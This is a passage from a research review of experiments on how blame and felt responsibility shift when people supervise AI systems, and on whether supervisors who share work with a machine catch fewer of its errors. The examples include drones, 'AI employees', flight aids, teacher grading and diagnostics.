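| You, loans too large to repay (study 3) | 59 | 48 |
| Someone else, discrimination (study 4) | 64 | 55 |
| You, discrimination (study 4) | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, the human got more blame with an AI partner. The gap ranged from 7 points to about 13 (the article's overview gives 14 for the falsified finances, but 13 agrees with its other calculations) and hardly depended on how serious the mistake was. In the fourth study, people went easier on themselves, giving "you" about 9 points less than someone else, but the gap between partners was similar.

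Nyilasy's group attributes this to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each partner seems to make its own choices. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second study, having an AI partner raised the human's share by 12 points on average, and differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5 of those points. The researchers tested two rival explanations and found support for neither: that working with an AI threatens employees' sense of their own worth, and that people see less mind in an AI than in a colleague.

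The evidence that autonomy explains the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, using similar sliders between the same two partners, so someone who had just moved one slider toward the human might have moved the next the same way for consistency. A better test would vary how much freedom the AI has and measure whether responsibility changes with it. The researchers also did not preregister any of the four studies, so readers cannot check whether the analyses were chosen before the data were seen. Still, the result went in the same direction every time, and it fits well with Avery's finding that judges' share of the fault was 9 points larger with an AI than with a human expert.

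The AI may still spare the officer some blame. If she had worked alone, all of the responsibility on a slider like this would have been hers. Participants gave her about half when she worked with a colleague and between half and two-thirds when she worked with an AI. The AI therefore reduced her share by less than a colleague did, but still by at least a third. However, none of these experiments asked participants to judge an employee who worked alone, so they might have blamed her just as severely in absolute terms with or without a partner.

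### Taking the AI off the list

Nguyen's mock jurors divided the fault for two accidents among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear fault in law and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. If blaming the AI had been sparing the user, the user's share should have grown in the second division.

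Only 97 verdicts, about a quarter of the total, had assigned the AI any fault that could be reassigned. In 71 of these (73%), Nguyen and colleagues found that the victim or the user ended up with more fault than before, beyond a small allowance for rounding. Only the user's fault increased in 31, only the victim's in 23, and both in 17. Users therefore took on more fault in about half of the verdicts that had originally blamed the AI.

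Some of this is arithmetic. Shares that must add up to 100 have to rise when one party drops out, even if the juror thinks no worse of anybody. Three jurors who judged a leaked manuscript happened to start from identical figures, and they show how differently the AI's 15% could travel:

| Verdict | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, before | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
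| First juror, after | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, after | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, after | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One juror treated the AI's fault as its deployer's. Another simply scaled everybody up in proportion. The juror in the last row gave extra fault to the author whose manuscript had leaked and to the editor who had used the AI, and let the company off some of what it had before. Measured against proportional scaling, the victim or the user gained in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%, and the user in only 16. (The other two verdicts had blamed nobody but the AI, so there was nothing to scale.)

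So for a minority of jurors, blaming the AI had reduced the blame on its user by more than arithmetic can explain. Even that may be a slight overestimate, because the study had no comparison group to show how much people change their figures just because they are asked again. Every juror learned that the AI could not be at fault.

Blaming the AI protects a loan officer less in court than in her manager's office. Real juries already assign blame without the AI as an option, but her manager can decide that the software was mostly at fault and take the matter no further.

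### What people say and what they pay for

People can judge someone harshly on a questionnaire but punish them leniently when punishing costs money. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured both judgment and punishment in a preregistered experiment. They first asked 60 people to choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while a charity received 40. Some had read advice to be selfish or to be generous, written by either another participant or the language model GPT-4. Others had no advice.

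A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They knew what kind of advice each person had received and who or what had written it, but did not read the advice itself. Each judge had 70 points and could spend up to 20 to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The researchers selected one judge in ten and carried out one of that judge's decisions with real money. Judges also used a 100-point scale to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser.

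Judges spent an average of 5.4 points to punish people who had been selfish without any advice. They spent 4.3 points if the person had followed selfish advice, whether it came from a human or the AI. Following the AI's advice therefore did let people off in part, reducing their punishment by about a fifth. Judges were harsher on people who had been selfish despite advice to be generous, spending 6.2 points if the advice came from a human and 6.0 if it came from the AI, which is not a significant difference.

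Judges gave a human adviser 38% of the responsibility for a selfish choice that followed the advice, and an AI adviser 36%. They therefore held a person who followed an AI's advice slightly more responsible than one who followed a human's, but they did not punish that person more. Leib and colleagues had not planned this analysis and treat it as exploratory.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the mismatch. Judges may not have cared enough about the difference to pay for it, or may have given the answers they thought looked best. The wording could also explain it, because the rating asked judges to split responsibility between two parties, while the punishment concerned only one. The researchers also raise the simpler possibility that the difference was too small to affect anyone's spending. Two points out of 100 would amount to a fraction of a penny.

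The larger effects are more relevant to a supervisor. Judges punished people less if they had followed bad advice and more if they had ignored good advice. They even spent slightly more on punishing people who had been generous against selfish advice (2.2 points) than people who had been generous without any advice (1.9 points). If bank managers react like this, an officer would be blamed less for a mistake if she had followed the software, and more if she had overruled it when it was right. She would then have a reason to accept doubtful recommendations even if nobody blamed the AI much. However, the experiment was about generosity rather than accuracy, and a manager may well be grateful to an officer who catches an expensive mistake.

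### Why the results point in different directions

The findings disagree partly because the human had more to do in some studies than in others. In the work of McManus and colleagues, blame shifted to others from people who merely used an autonomous car, while drivers who had taken the wheel in Avery's stories kept nearly all of it. Participants seem to base blame on who could still have changed the outcome, and a person who must approve every decision could always have said no. The human's role also mattered within supervision in an experiment using stories based on four real AI failures. People faulted a human who monitored an AI less than one who received its recommendations and made the decision. The loan officer makes the decision, so she should expect more blame than a monitor would get.

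The experiments also differ in what participants were told about the cause. Meier and colleagues specified who had broken a norm, and participants blamed humans and machines by the same standard. Nyilasy and colleagues said only that the team had made a mistake, and participants assumed that the human had been in charge. After a real failure, people often know only that something went wrong, and they learn who caused it as investigators find out more. They might therefore put most of the blame on an officer in the week after a scandal and less a year later, if they are still following the case.

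A full investigation might not help her. The records that show the software read only half of the applicant's income would probably also show that she never opened his payslips. The shared-driving experiment suggests that when both parties have plainly erred, people blame the machine less.

Finally, researchers measured blame in different ways. The findings that a human gets more blame when working with an AI than with another human come mostly from studies where participants used sliders to split responsibility between the two. When participants decided what to do to one person's pay, that extra blame disappeared. In the advice experiment, having an AI adviser protected the decision-maker exactly as well as having a human one, and in the puzzle experiment, delegating to an AI protected the delegator at least as well as delegating to a human. A manager writing an officer's annual review is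 in much the same position as the participants who decided pay, because only the officer's pay is at stake.

The two kinds of measurement agree better about an officer who would otherwise have worked alone. Following an AI's advice cut punishment by a fifth, and an active driving assistant lowered the driver's responsibility by 28 points out of 200. Reductions of that size leave most of the blame with the human. An officer who knows about them has somewhat less reason to open the payslips, but hardly an excuse to stop. She would probably be blamed even less if the bank let the software decide and asked her only to monitor it, and she would then also see fewer of the files in which she could have caught a mistake.

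## Do supervisors feel less responsible when an AI shares the work?

How carefully the loan officer checks a file may depend on how responsible she feels for the decision and how much blame she expects if it goes wrong. Experiments on people who supervise AI provide much more evidence about how responsible they feel than about how much blame they expect.

The usual reason to think supervisors will feel less responsible is diffusion of responsibility. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, reports that this happens with automated systems as well as with co-workers. It can happen without anyone blaming the AI, so if supervisors felt less responsible, that alone would not show that they expect the AI to take the blame.

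### A drone with one option

Faas and colleagues put 274 people in charge of a simulated delivery drone to see how freedom to choose affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. Each person watched ten 40-second flights. An alarm sounded when the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some participants could select any of the six. For the others, an AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

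The AI's support was perfectly accurate for the first nine flights. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever action participants chose, so that all of them would have a failure to judge. They then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale, and rated the responsibility of the system and its developer in the same way.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups, and much less responsible than those with two. Reducing the options from six to two had no detectable effect. By a standard formula, the number of options accounts for about a third of the variation in felt responsibility.

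Participants who had a choice still felt responsible for the last crash, even though nobody could have prevented it. This suggests that felt responsibility depends on seeming to have a choice, whether or not any option would have worked. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that observers similarly blame drivers for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

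The questionnaire also asked about the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions. Participants rated statements such as "I caused the drone to crash" and "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone". Those with one option saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash, and felt that they had understood less. Their lower sense of responsibility may have been an accurate judgment rather than an excuse, since they had decided almost nothing and were less responsible by the researchers' own test of contribution and understanding.

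If participants had excused themselves by blaming the AI, they should have rated it more responsible as they rated themselves less responsible. The paper is inconsistent about whether this happened. Its abstract says that judgments of both the AI and the developer stayed the same across the groups. The results section reports the same for the developer but a significant difference for the AI between the groups with one option and six (p < 0.02). It says only that ratings of the AI "varied more", so the direction is unclear. Any difference was small, because by the same formula the number of options accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings of the AI, compared with a third of the variation in felt responsibility. People with one option therefore felt much less responsible without holding the AI or its developer much more responsible.

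This doesn't fit well with the suspected causal chain, in which supervisors feel less responsible because the AI will take the blame. The drone supervisors seem to have felt less responsible because they contributed less to the outcome. But each rating comes from a single statement about being "responsible for the crash", which some participants may have taken to mean causing the crash rather than being morally responsible for it.

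Participants in every group gave the AI some responsibility, about as much as they gave its developer. Faas and colleagues worry that supervisors who treat an AI as a moral agent might wrongly assume that its recommendations already account for moral considerations. A loan officer who believes the software has considered whether a refusal is fair has less reason to consider that herself.

The group with one option also decided faster and more accurately than the others, but the experiment cannot show whether feeling less responsible makes people worse supervisors. In every flight that counted toward accuracy, the only available action was the right one, so participants could go wrong only by failing to choose it. The AI never made an error that a more careful person could have caught.

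Real supervisors may also feel less responsible than these participants did. After each decision, participants had to explain in writing which information they had used and why they had not chosen the other actions. Having to justify a choice may make people feel more responsible for it, and few loan officers have to do that for every file.

### An AI on the organization chart

Office workers who supervise AI can usually correct a draft or send it back. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers feel less responsible for a draft when their company presents the AI that wrote it as an employee. Such an "AI employee" has a defined role and may have a name and a job title. The researchers illustrate this with "Heath Ledger", an AI that processes a finance department's invoices and receives monthly performance reviews, though a human manager must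 still approve each payment. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers they surveyed, 23% said their organization already listed AI agents on its org or workflow charts.

In the experiment, 813 of these managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. Some read that they had used an AI tool to produce the drafts, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same under all three descriptions. The managers then divided 100 points of accountability for the documents, mainly among themselves, their team, the organization's leadership and the AI system. The question asked whom the managers themselves held accountable, so it comes closer to measuring felt responsibility than expected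 blame.

| Managers | Own share, AI tool | Change if "AI employee" | AI's share, AI tool | Change if "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | −1.7 | 14 | +3.2 |
| No AI agents on the chart | 62 | +0.5 | 12 | +1.7 |
| AI agents on the chart | 51 | −9.3 | 19 | +8.4 |

Managers as a whole kept well over half of the accountability for themselves, with no significant difference between drafts from an AI tool and drafts from an AI employee. But managers whose organizations already had AI agents on the org chart kept about 9 points less when the drafts came from the AI employee, ALEX-3, than when they came from the tool. When told that a human employee had written the drafts, these managers kept, if anything, slightly more than with the tool.

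Wiles and colleagues argue that calling an AI an employee matters only where people have reason to take the title seriously. A manager who has never seen an AI on an organization chart may assume ALEX-3 was made up for the study. The researchers checked whether AI use, industry or company size could explain the result instead, and none reproduced the pattern.

The evidence is still weaker than a sample of 813 would suggest. If 23% of participants worked in organizations with AI agents on the org chart, as in the original survey, there were about 190 such managers, or about 60 for each version of the story. The stories also differed in more than the AI's title. Managers had "recently started using" the tool, but ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, which may have made it seem more dependable. Managers had also, in a sense, produced the tool's drafts themselves, whereas they only supervised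 ALEX-3, and people may feel more responsible for work they produce than for work they review.

Even when the drafts came from a tool, managers in organizations that list AI agents on their organization chart kept 51 points, compared with 62 elsewhere. This gap is slightly bigger than the effect of the AI employee story, but the researchers did not assign managers to organizations at random. Organizations that list AI agents tend to be larger, and their participating managers were more junior, so they may have had less to answer for with or without AI.

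Some summaries of the research leave out how limited the effect was. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers in which individual accountability fell by 9 points, but doesn't mention that the study's draft reported this fall only in organizations with AI agents on their charts. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that people working with humanlike AI were in effect becoming lazier because they felt able to shift accountability to the technology. Managers in organizations that listed AI agents did catch fewer errors when ALEX-3 had written the drafts, but managers elsewhere showed little sign of this or of the fall in accountability.

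### What supervisors expect from others

The drone supervisors and the managers gave their own judgments and did not have to predict anyone else's. Faas's questionnaire asked participants how much they were to blame and how severely they should be punished, but not what anyone else would think or do. The drone supervisors also had no real consequences to expect from crashing a simulated drone.

Some managers may expect the AI to take the blame for its mistakes. When Wiles and colleagues asked one manager whose fault such a mistake is, the manager conceded that nobody would give the AI a low performance review or withhold its bonus, but said "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Wiles takes the opposite view in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, saying that every agent has a human owner who will be held responsible if the agent does something wrong. If both describe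 workplaces accurately, some managers are relying on an excuse that their employers will not accept.

The researchers call this gap an "accountability wedge". People may regard an AI as responsible, but a company can discipline only humans.

Supervisors cannot easily find out whether they will be blamed when an AI goes wrong. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports that answers vary widely across studies and include the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports an experiment in which outside observers considered the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a completely autonomous one.

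Observers hold a supervisor less responsible when she has less control, just as the drone supervisors felt less responsible when they had less. People may even expect to get more of the blame when they work with an AI than with a colleague, since Nyilasy's participants took on more responsibility with an AI partner when they imagined being the loan employee.

Managers and their staff may also disagree about what a supervisor could have done. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 78% of company leaders believed employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed. The survey covered 1,416 people in the United States, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). People blame someone more if they think she could have prevented the harm, so a manager who believes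 the officer was properly trained will probably judge her more harshly than she would judge herself. The survey results do not show whether employees foresee this.

### Real and apparent choices

The drone experiment and the managers' answers suggest that a supervisor can still feel largely responsible for work she shares with an AI, as long as she has something to decide. If the bank's software rules out a few unsuitable loan terms and the officer chooses among the rest, she will probably feel as responsible as before, but she will probably feel much less responsible if all she can do is press a single button. Giving the software a name and a place on the organization chart might also make her feel less responsible, though the evidence for this is weaker.

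Many supervisors probably have something to decide, because only 17% of respondents in the Wharton survey said their companies let AI agents act autonomously. But a company can require human approval without giving the human a useful alternative. Participants in the drone experiment who had only one option could always reject it, but did so in about 3% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was rare because it could not have resolved the emergency, which made rejection a "pseudo-choice". A loan officer would be in a similar position if she could reject the software's refusal but could not grant the loan.

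Faas's group warns that designers might be tempted to offer pseudo-choices so that supervisors appear to be in control, and argues that such oversight should not satisfy the EU's AI Act. It would be difficult to detect this problem by asking supervisors how responsible they feel, because on the tenth flight, participants with at least two options felt responsible even though every option led to a crash. If the bank's screen hid the payslips but let the officer approve or refuse the loan, she might feel fully responsible for a wrongful refusal that she had no way to recognize.

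## Do people who hand responsibility to a machine catch fewer errors?

To find out whether people who hand responsibility to a machine catch fewer errors, researchers must record both how responsible those people feel and how many errors they catch. Three experiments recorded something close to both, with students in a flight simulator, students inspecting circuit boards, and teachers marking schoolwork. In all three, people handled at least some kinds of error worse when they worked with a machine. There is much weaker evidence that they did so because they felt less responsible.

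### When people say the machine took over

Skitka ran the flight experiment for NASA in the 1990s to test her assumption that people who hand decisions to automation become less vigilant. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft lined up with a moving target, and pressed one button when the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map and others when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a monitoring aid that displayed a message when they needed to respond and recommended what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were.

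The flights contained 100 events that called for a response, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka counted any response as noticing the event, even pressing the wrong button, so a miss meant that the student did nothing. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong recommendation that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

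Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) argued that the gap between students with and without the aid should "set off alarm bells of concern" about modern cockpits. But students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was right about the other 88 events. A bank that took the software away from its officers to make them more vigilant might make more wrong decisions.

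After the last flight, students with the aid rated how far they agreed that it "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the waypoints. Skitka correlated these and other answers with the number of errors each student had made:

| What students said afterwards | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
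| The aid helped me respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of events with a wrong instruction | −0.35 | −0.44 |

Students who said they had handed more responsibility to the machine made more omission and commission errors. Because the sample was only 39 students, the true correlation with omission errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.66. The correlation with commission errors could be as low as about 0.43, which is still fairly strong.

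Agreeing that the aid took over responsibility comes close to describing the errors themselves. A student who waited for the aid's messages instead of watching the gauges would probably agree that she had off-loaded responsibility for the gauges. But she might only mean that she had left the watching to the aid, and still think that any missed reading was her own fault. In that case, the correlation mostly shows that students who relied on the aid a lot also relied on it when it was wrong.

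Trust could also explain the result. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made almost as many extra errors as students who said they had off-loaded responsibility, and many of them were probably the same people. Someone who thinks an aid is accurate has a good reason to rely on it instead of checking the gauges. Skitka correlated each belief with the errors separately, so we can't tell from her figures whether off-loading responsibility had any effect beyond that of trusting the aid.

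The last two rows of the table seem to support the opposite prediction, that people who think badly of a system watch it more closely. Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. (Skitka's discussion has this backwards. She writes that students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her measure was the percentage of failures, so a negative correlation means the reverse.) However, students who caught the aid's failures were also in the best position to know how many there had been, so their vigilance may have caused their low opinion of the aid. Distrust also did not prevent errors in the group as a whole. On average, students thought the aid announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, and they still missed two in five of the events it left out.

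### Feeling responsible while missing errors

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) asked people more directly whether they felt responsible and recorded how they searched. Over about 90 minutes, 42 students looked for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. A program blurred each picture except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board a student looked at and for how long.

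Half of the students worked alone. The others double-checked boards after a robot arm called Panda, which appeared to photograph each board and mark its defects in red. Panda actually inspected nothing, and the researchers had placed the marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 boards, but on the last 80 they left out five of the 24 defects.

Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, and students who worked alone found 4.2. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, which appears to come from a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance, although the researchers had predicted its direction.

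The experiment is useful because the two groups were similar in several ways. Over the first three-quarters of the boards, both uncovered roughly nine-tenths of each picture and spent about the same time on it. Both agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search. Both also agreed with the statement "I felt responsible for the task", with no significant difference between them.

This counts against the idea that students missed defects because they felt less responsible. Students who worked with the robot missed more defects than those who worked alone, but they did not report feeling less responsible. The researchers suggest that these students kept looking at the boards without taking in what they saw, and compare them with airline pilots who looked at the display showing their autopilot's mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight.

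The result is not decisive, because the researchers chose a sample that could reliably detect only large differences between the groups. They also asked only one question about responsibility, at the end, when few people would want to admit they hadn't felt responsible. The question may also have meant different things to the two groups. A student who was double-checking could feel fully responsible for the double-check and still think finding the defects was mainly Panda's job. People's accounts of their own effort are generally a poor guide to their performance. In an earlier experiment that Cymek's group describes, people who filled gift bags alongside a robot tended to report less effort, but they worked just as fast and as accurately.

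The missed defects also have a simpler explanation. By the time the robot's marks became unreliable, the students checking them had examined 240 boards without finding a defect that the robot had missed, so they had good reason to expect the same of the next board. The students who worked alone had been finding about four in every five defects, so they had far more practice at spotting them. Either difference could make a person miss defects while feeling entirely responsible for finding them.

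A bank that measures monitoring by what officers open and how long they take would miss this kind of inattention. Its records might show that the officer kept every payslip open for a minute, even though she had not really read the income figure on any of them.

People can similarly lose vigilance when they share work with another person. Cymek and Manzey had pairs of people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first checker made almost no mistakes, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who checked alone. Skitka's second experiment suggests something similar. She had 144 students fly with the monitoring aid, either alone or in pairs, and told both members of each pair to watch for events. Students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, and pairs did no better than individuals. If each member had watched as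 well as a lone student, and their misses had been independent, a pair would have missed only about 0.6. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they may have been distracted rather than relying on the pilot.

If a human partner has the same effect as a machine, the effect need not depend on the machine's usefulness as a scapegoat. A second checker may relax because the first is good at the job, even if nobody would blame the first for a mistake.

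### Holding the machine responsible

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether professionals correct a machine's mistake as readily as a colleague's. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five parts were correct. Each teacher also saw a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. The mark was always wrong. For some teachers the student had got four parts right and deserved an 8, which made the 5 too harsh. For others the student had got only one part right and deserved a 2, which made it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

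| Mark shown to the teacher | Distance from the fair mark, colleague | Distance from the fair mark, AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5, when the work deserved 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, when the work deserved 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left harsh marks further from the fair mark when they thought an AI, rather than a human colleague, had given them. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points (p = 0.003), or 22% of the distance from the fair mark when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark. Without these adjustments, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the difference was well within chance.

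A wrongful refusal is more like a harsh mark than a lenient one. If loan officers behave like these teachers, they would be more likely to miss a wrongful refusal by the software than one by a junior analyst, but no more likely to miss a wrongful approval.

The contrast between harsh and lenient marks warrants a little caution. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered a plan for the study in advance, but the public part of it describes only a comparison between human and AI graders, with 600 participants, and does not mention separating harsh marks from lenient ones. However, when the researchers analysed harsh and lenient marks together, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between them, which makes a fluke less likely.

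Goulas and colleagues also tried to explain why teachers deferred to the harsh AI. After giving their own mark, teachers rated the original grader's ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and comprehension on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much of the AI label's effect passed through each rating. For harsh marks, they attributed about 73% of the effect to perceived ability and about 47% to perceived responsibility.

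These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the others, so when an analysis includes only one rating, that rating's share includes part of what the others would explain. Similarly, height alone might account for 70% of the differences in children's shoe sizes and weight alone for 50%, because taller children are usually heavier. The 47% is therefore not a separate contribution from responsibility, and most of it might disappear in an analysis that also included ability. The percentages also depend on the total used. Goulas and colleagues divided by 0.30, but the paths in these analyses add up to 0.34, which would make the shares about 64% and 42%.

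Teachers rated how responsible the grader was, not how responsible they felt. Goulas and colleagues take a high rating to mean that a teacher saw the AI as accountable for its decisions, but elsewhere they write of its "sense of responsibility", which sounds more like conscientiousness. Teachers' ratings of responsibility and fairness were especially close, so many of them may have been judging whether the grader did its work properly. A teacher could think the AI graded properly and still regard the student's final mark as entirely her own decision. She could also expect the head teacher to blame her alone if the mark was wrong.

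Another problem is that teachers rated the grader after giving the mark, so the mark could have influenced the ratings. The researchers chose this order to keep the questions from influencing the mark. But as Silicon Canals points out, teachers who had accepted the grader's mark then had a motive to rate the grader well.

There is a more basic difficulty with the explanation, because the teachers rated the AI lower than the human colleague for both harsh and lenient marks. An indirect effect of this kind is the product of two numbers:

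indirect effect = (change in the rating caused by the AI label) × (change in the distance from the fair mark for each extra point of the rating)

Goulas and colleagues report a product of 0.143 for responsibility and harsh marks. They interpret it as the product of two positive numbers, meaning that the AI label raised the responsibility rating and a higher rating led teachers to leave the mark alone. But if teachers rated the AI as less responsible, the first number is negative, and the second must be negative too for the product to be positive. Teachers who thought the grader less responsible would then have left the harsh mark further from the fair one. That is close to the reverse of the published explanation, unless adjusting for teachers' backgrounds somehow turned the AI's lower ratings into higher ones.

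Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem more competent. People still rated the harsh AI as less able than the harsh human, though the gap was smaller than for lenient marks. Even if a harsh AI seemed more competent than a lenient one, that would not explain their result, because their analysis compares a harsh AI with a harsh human.

The same figures could arise without any deference if some teachers give high scores to everyone, students and graders alike. Their generosity would bring them closer to the fair mark when the work deserves an 8 and take them further from it when the work deserves a 2. Combined with the AI's lower ratings, this would make the indirect effect positive for harsh marks and negative for lenient ones, as the researchers found. They adjusted for how generously each teacher marked one earlier exercise, but a single exercise is a rough measure of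 generosity.

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so they have good evidence for their main result, that the AI label made teachers correct harsh marks less. They have very little evidence that the label did this by shifting responsibility.

### Trust and tiredness

Trust in the machine's ability explains several of these findings more simply than responsibility does. People look less carefully for errors when they do not expect any, and the circuit-board students had no reason to expect any until the robot started missing defects. In the flight simulator, believing that the aid improved accuracy was associated with about as many errors as handing responsibility to it.

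But what people say about their trust is a poor guide to what they accept. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers had rated the AI as less competent, less fair and less accountable than a colleague. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way," she said. Her comparison shows that a profession can have a low opinion of AI and still let its mistakes through. But because it compares average ratings with average corrections, it doesn't show that the most distrustful teachers were the least vigilant.

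*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 experiment mostly involving nurses, found a similar mismatch. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that people may accept a recommendation because it is plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. Any of these reasons could lead a loan officer to accept a refusal from software she complains about every day. This finding counts against the opposite prediction, which depends on blame producing distrust that changes behaviour.

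A person's general opinion of AI may matter less than what she expects of a particular recommendation. A teacher can think that AI should not grade children and still assume that there was some reason for a particular grade of 5. To compare trust with responsibility fairly, researchers would need to ask people how likely each recommendation was to be wrong before they decided what to do with it.

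Tiredness is a less convincing alternative explanation. It certainly affects how people check. The circuit-board students went from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11 over the session, although practice may explain much of that. But both groups sped up by the same amount, and the group working after the robot still missed more defects. Skitka's students all flew for the same length of time and found the work equally difficult with or without the aid. The typical teacher finished the survey in only about seven minutes. An officer on her fortieth file of the day may well miss errors because she is tired, but tiredness does not explain why people in these experiments missed more when a machine was involved.

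### Errors that careful people miss

Supervisors can also miss an error because they cannot recognize it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then made it less reliable in steps. The system was right 90% of the time at first, then 60%, then 50%, and finally never, according to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026). The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

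The AI was always wrong in the last stage, so the physicians must have disagreed with it in at least 58% of cases to get that many right. They had not simply handed their decisions to it, yet most of them did not conclude that it was malfunctioning. Someone who overrules a system case by case without noticing that it has broken down can't alert its developers to the failure.

The researchers also tested cognitive forcing, which required some physicians to form their own opinion before they saw the AI's. This should help people who could recognize the error but leave the thinking to the machine. It did not improve the physicians' performance. In the last stage, those who formed their own opinion first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers conclude that physicians may find such malfunctions difficult to detect. Feeling more responsible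 for the answer will not do much to help a physician who cannot tell from the sound whether a heart is healthy. The researchers recommend that AI systems provide cues, such as a warning when their answer is uncertain.

Neely notes that 38% of the physicians were still in training and that the system failed far more abruptly than most do in practice. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual information in the last stage, which probably made diagnosis harder with or without AI. The fall in accuracy therefore cannot all be due to the system's bad advice.

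Radiologists reading mammograms are a clearer case of people following advice they had some ability to reject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

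Experience helped a great deal, probably because experienced radiologists could better judge the images themselves. But even they got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong, so a supervisor can know the work well and still accept bad advice. Experienced staff may also feel more responsible than beginners, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from that rather than from skill.

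The teachers had the information to correct the mark, but many did not. The list in front of them showed that four of the five parts were correct, which makes 8 out of 10. Goulas and colleagues made the task this easy so that a failure to correct the mark would reflect reluctance to overrule its source, not a lack of information. Loan officers will face some errors they can easily check and others they may struggle to recognise. If the payslips in the file show a higher income than the system recorded, the officer is in the teachers' position. If the system has misjudged the risk that a self-employed plumber will default, the officer may be more like a physician listening to an unfamiliar heart sound.

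### Testing expected blame directly

It is still quite possible that feeling less responsible makes people check less. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers kept less accountability for an "AI employee's" drafts and also caught fewer errors in them, but the "employee" label might have caused each effect separately, perhaps by making the AI seem more dependable. Experiments that make people answerable for their work are better evidence that responsibility matters. *Accountability and automation bias* reports fewer omission and commission errors among people who had to account for their performance. But the circuit-board students missed defects while feeling responsible. Most likely, responsibility has some effect on checking but is not the main reason people miss more errors when they work with a machine.

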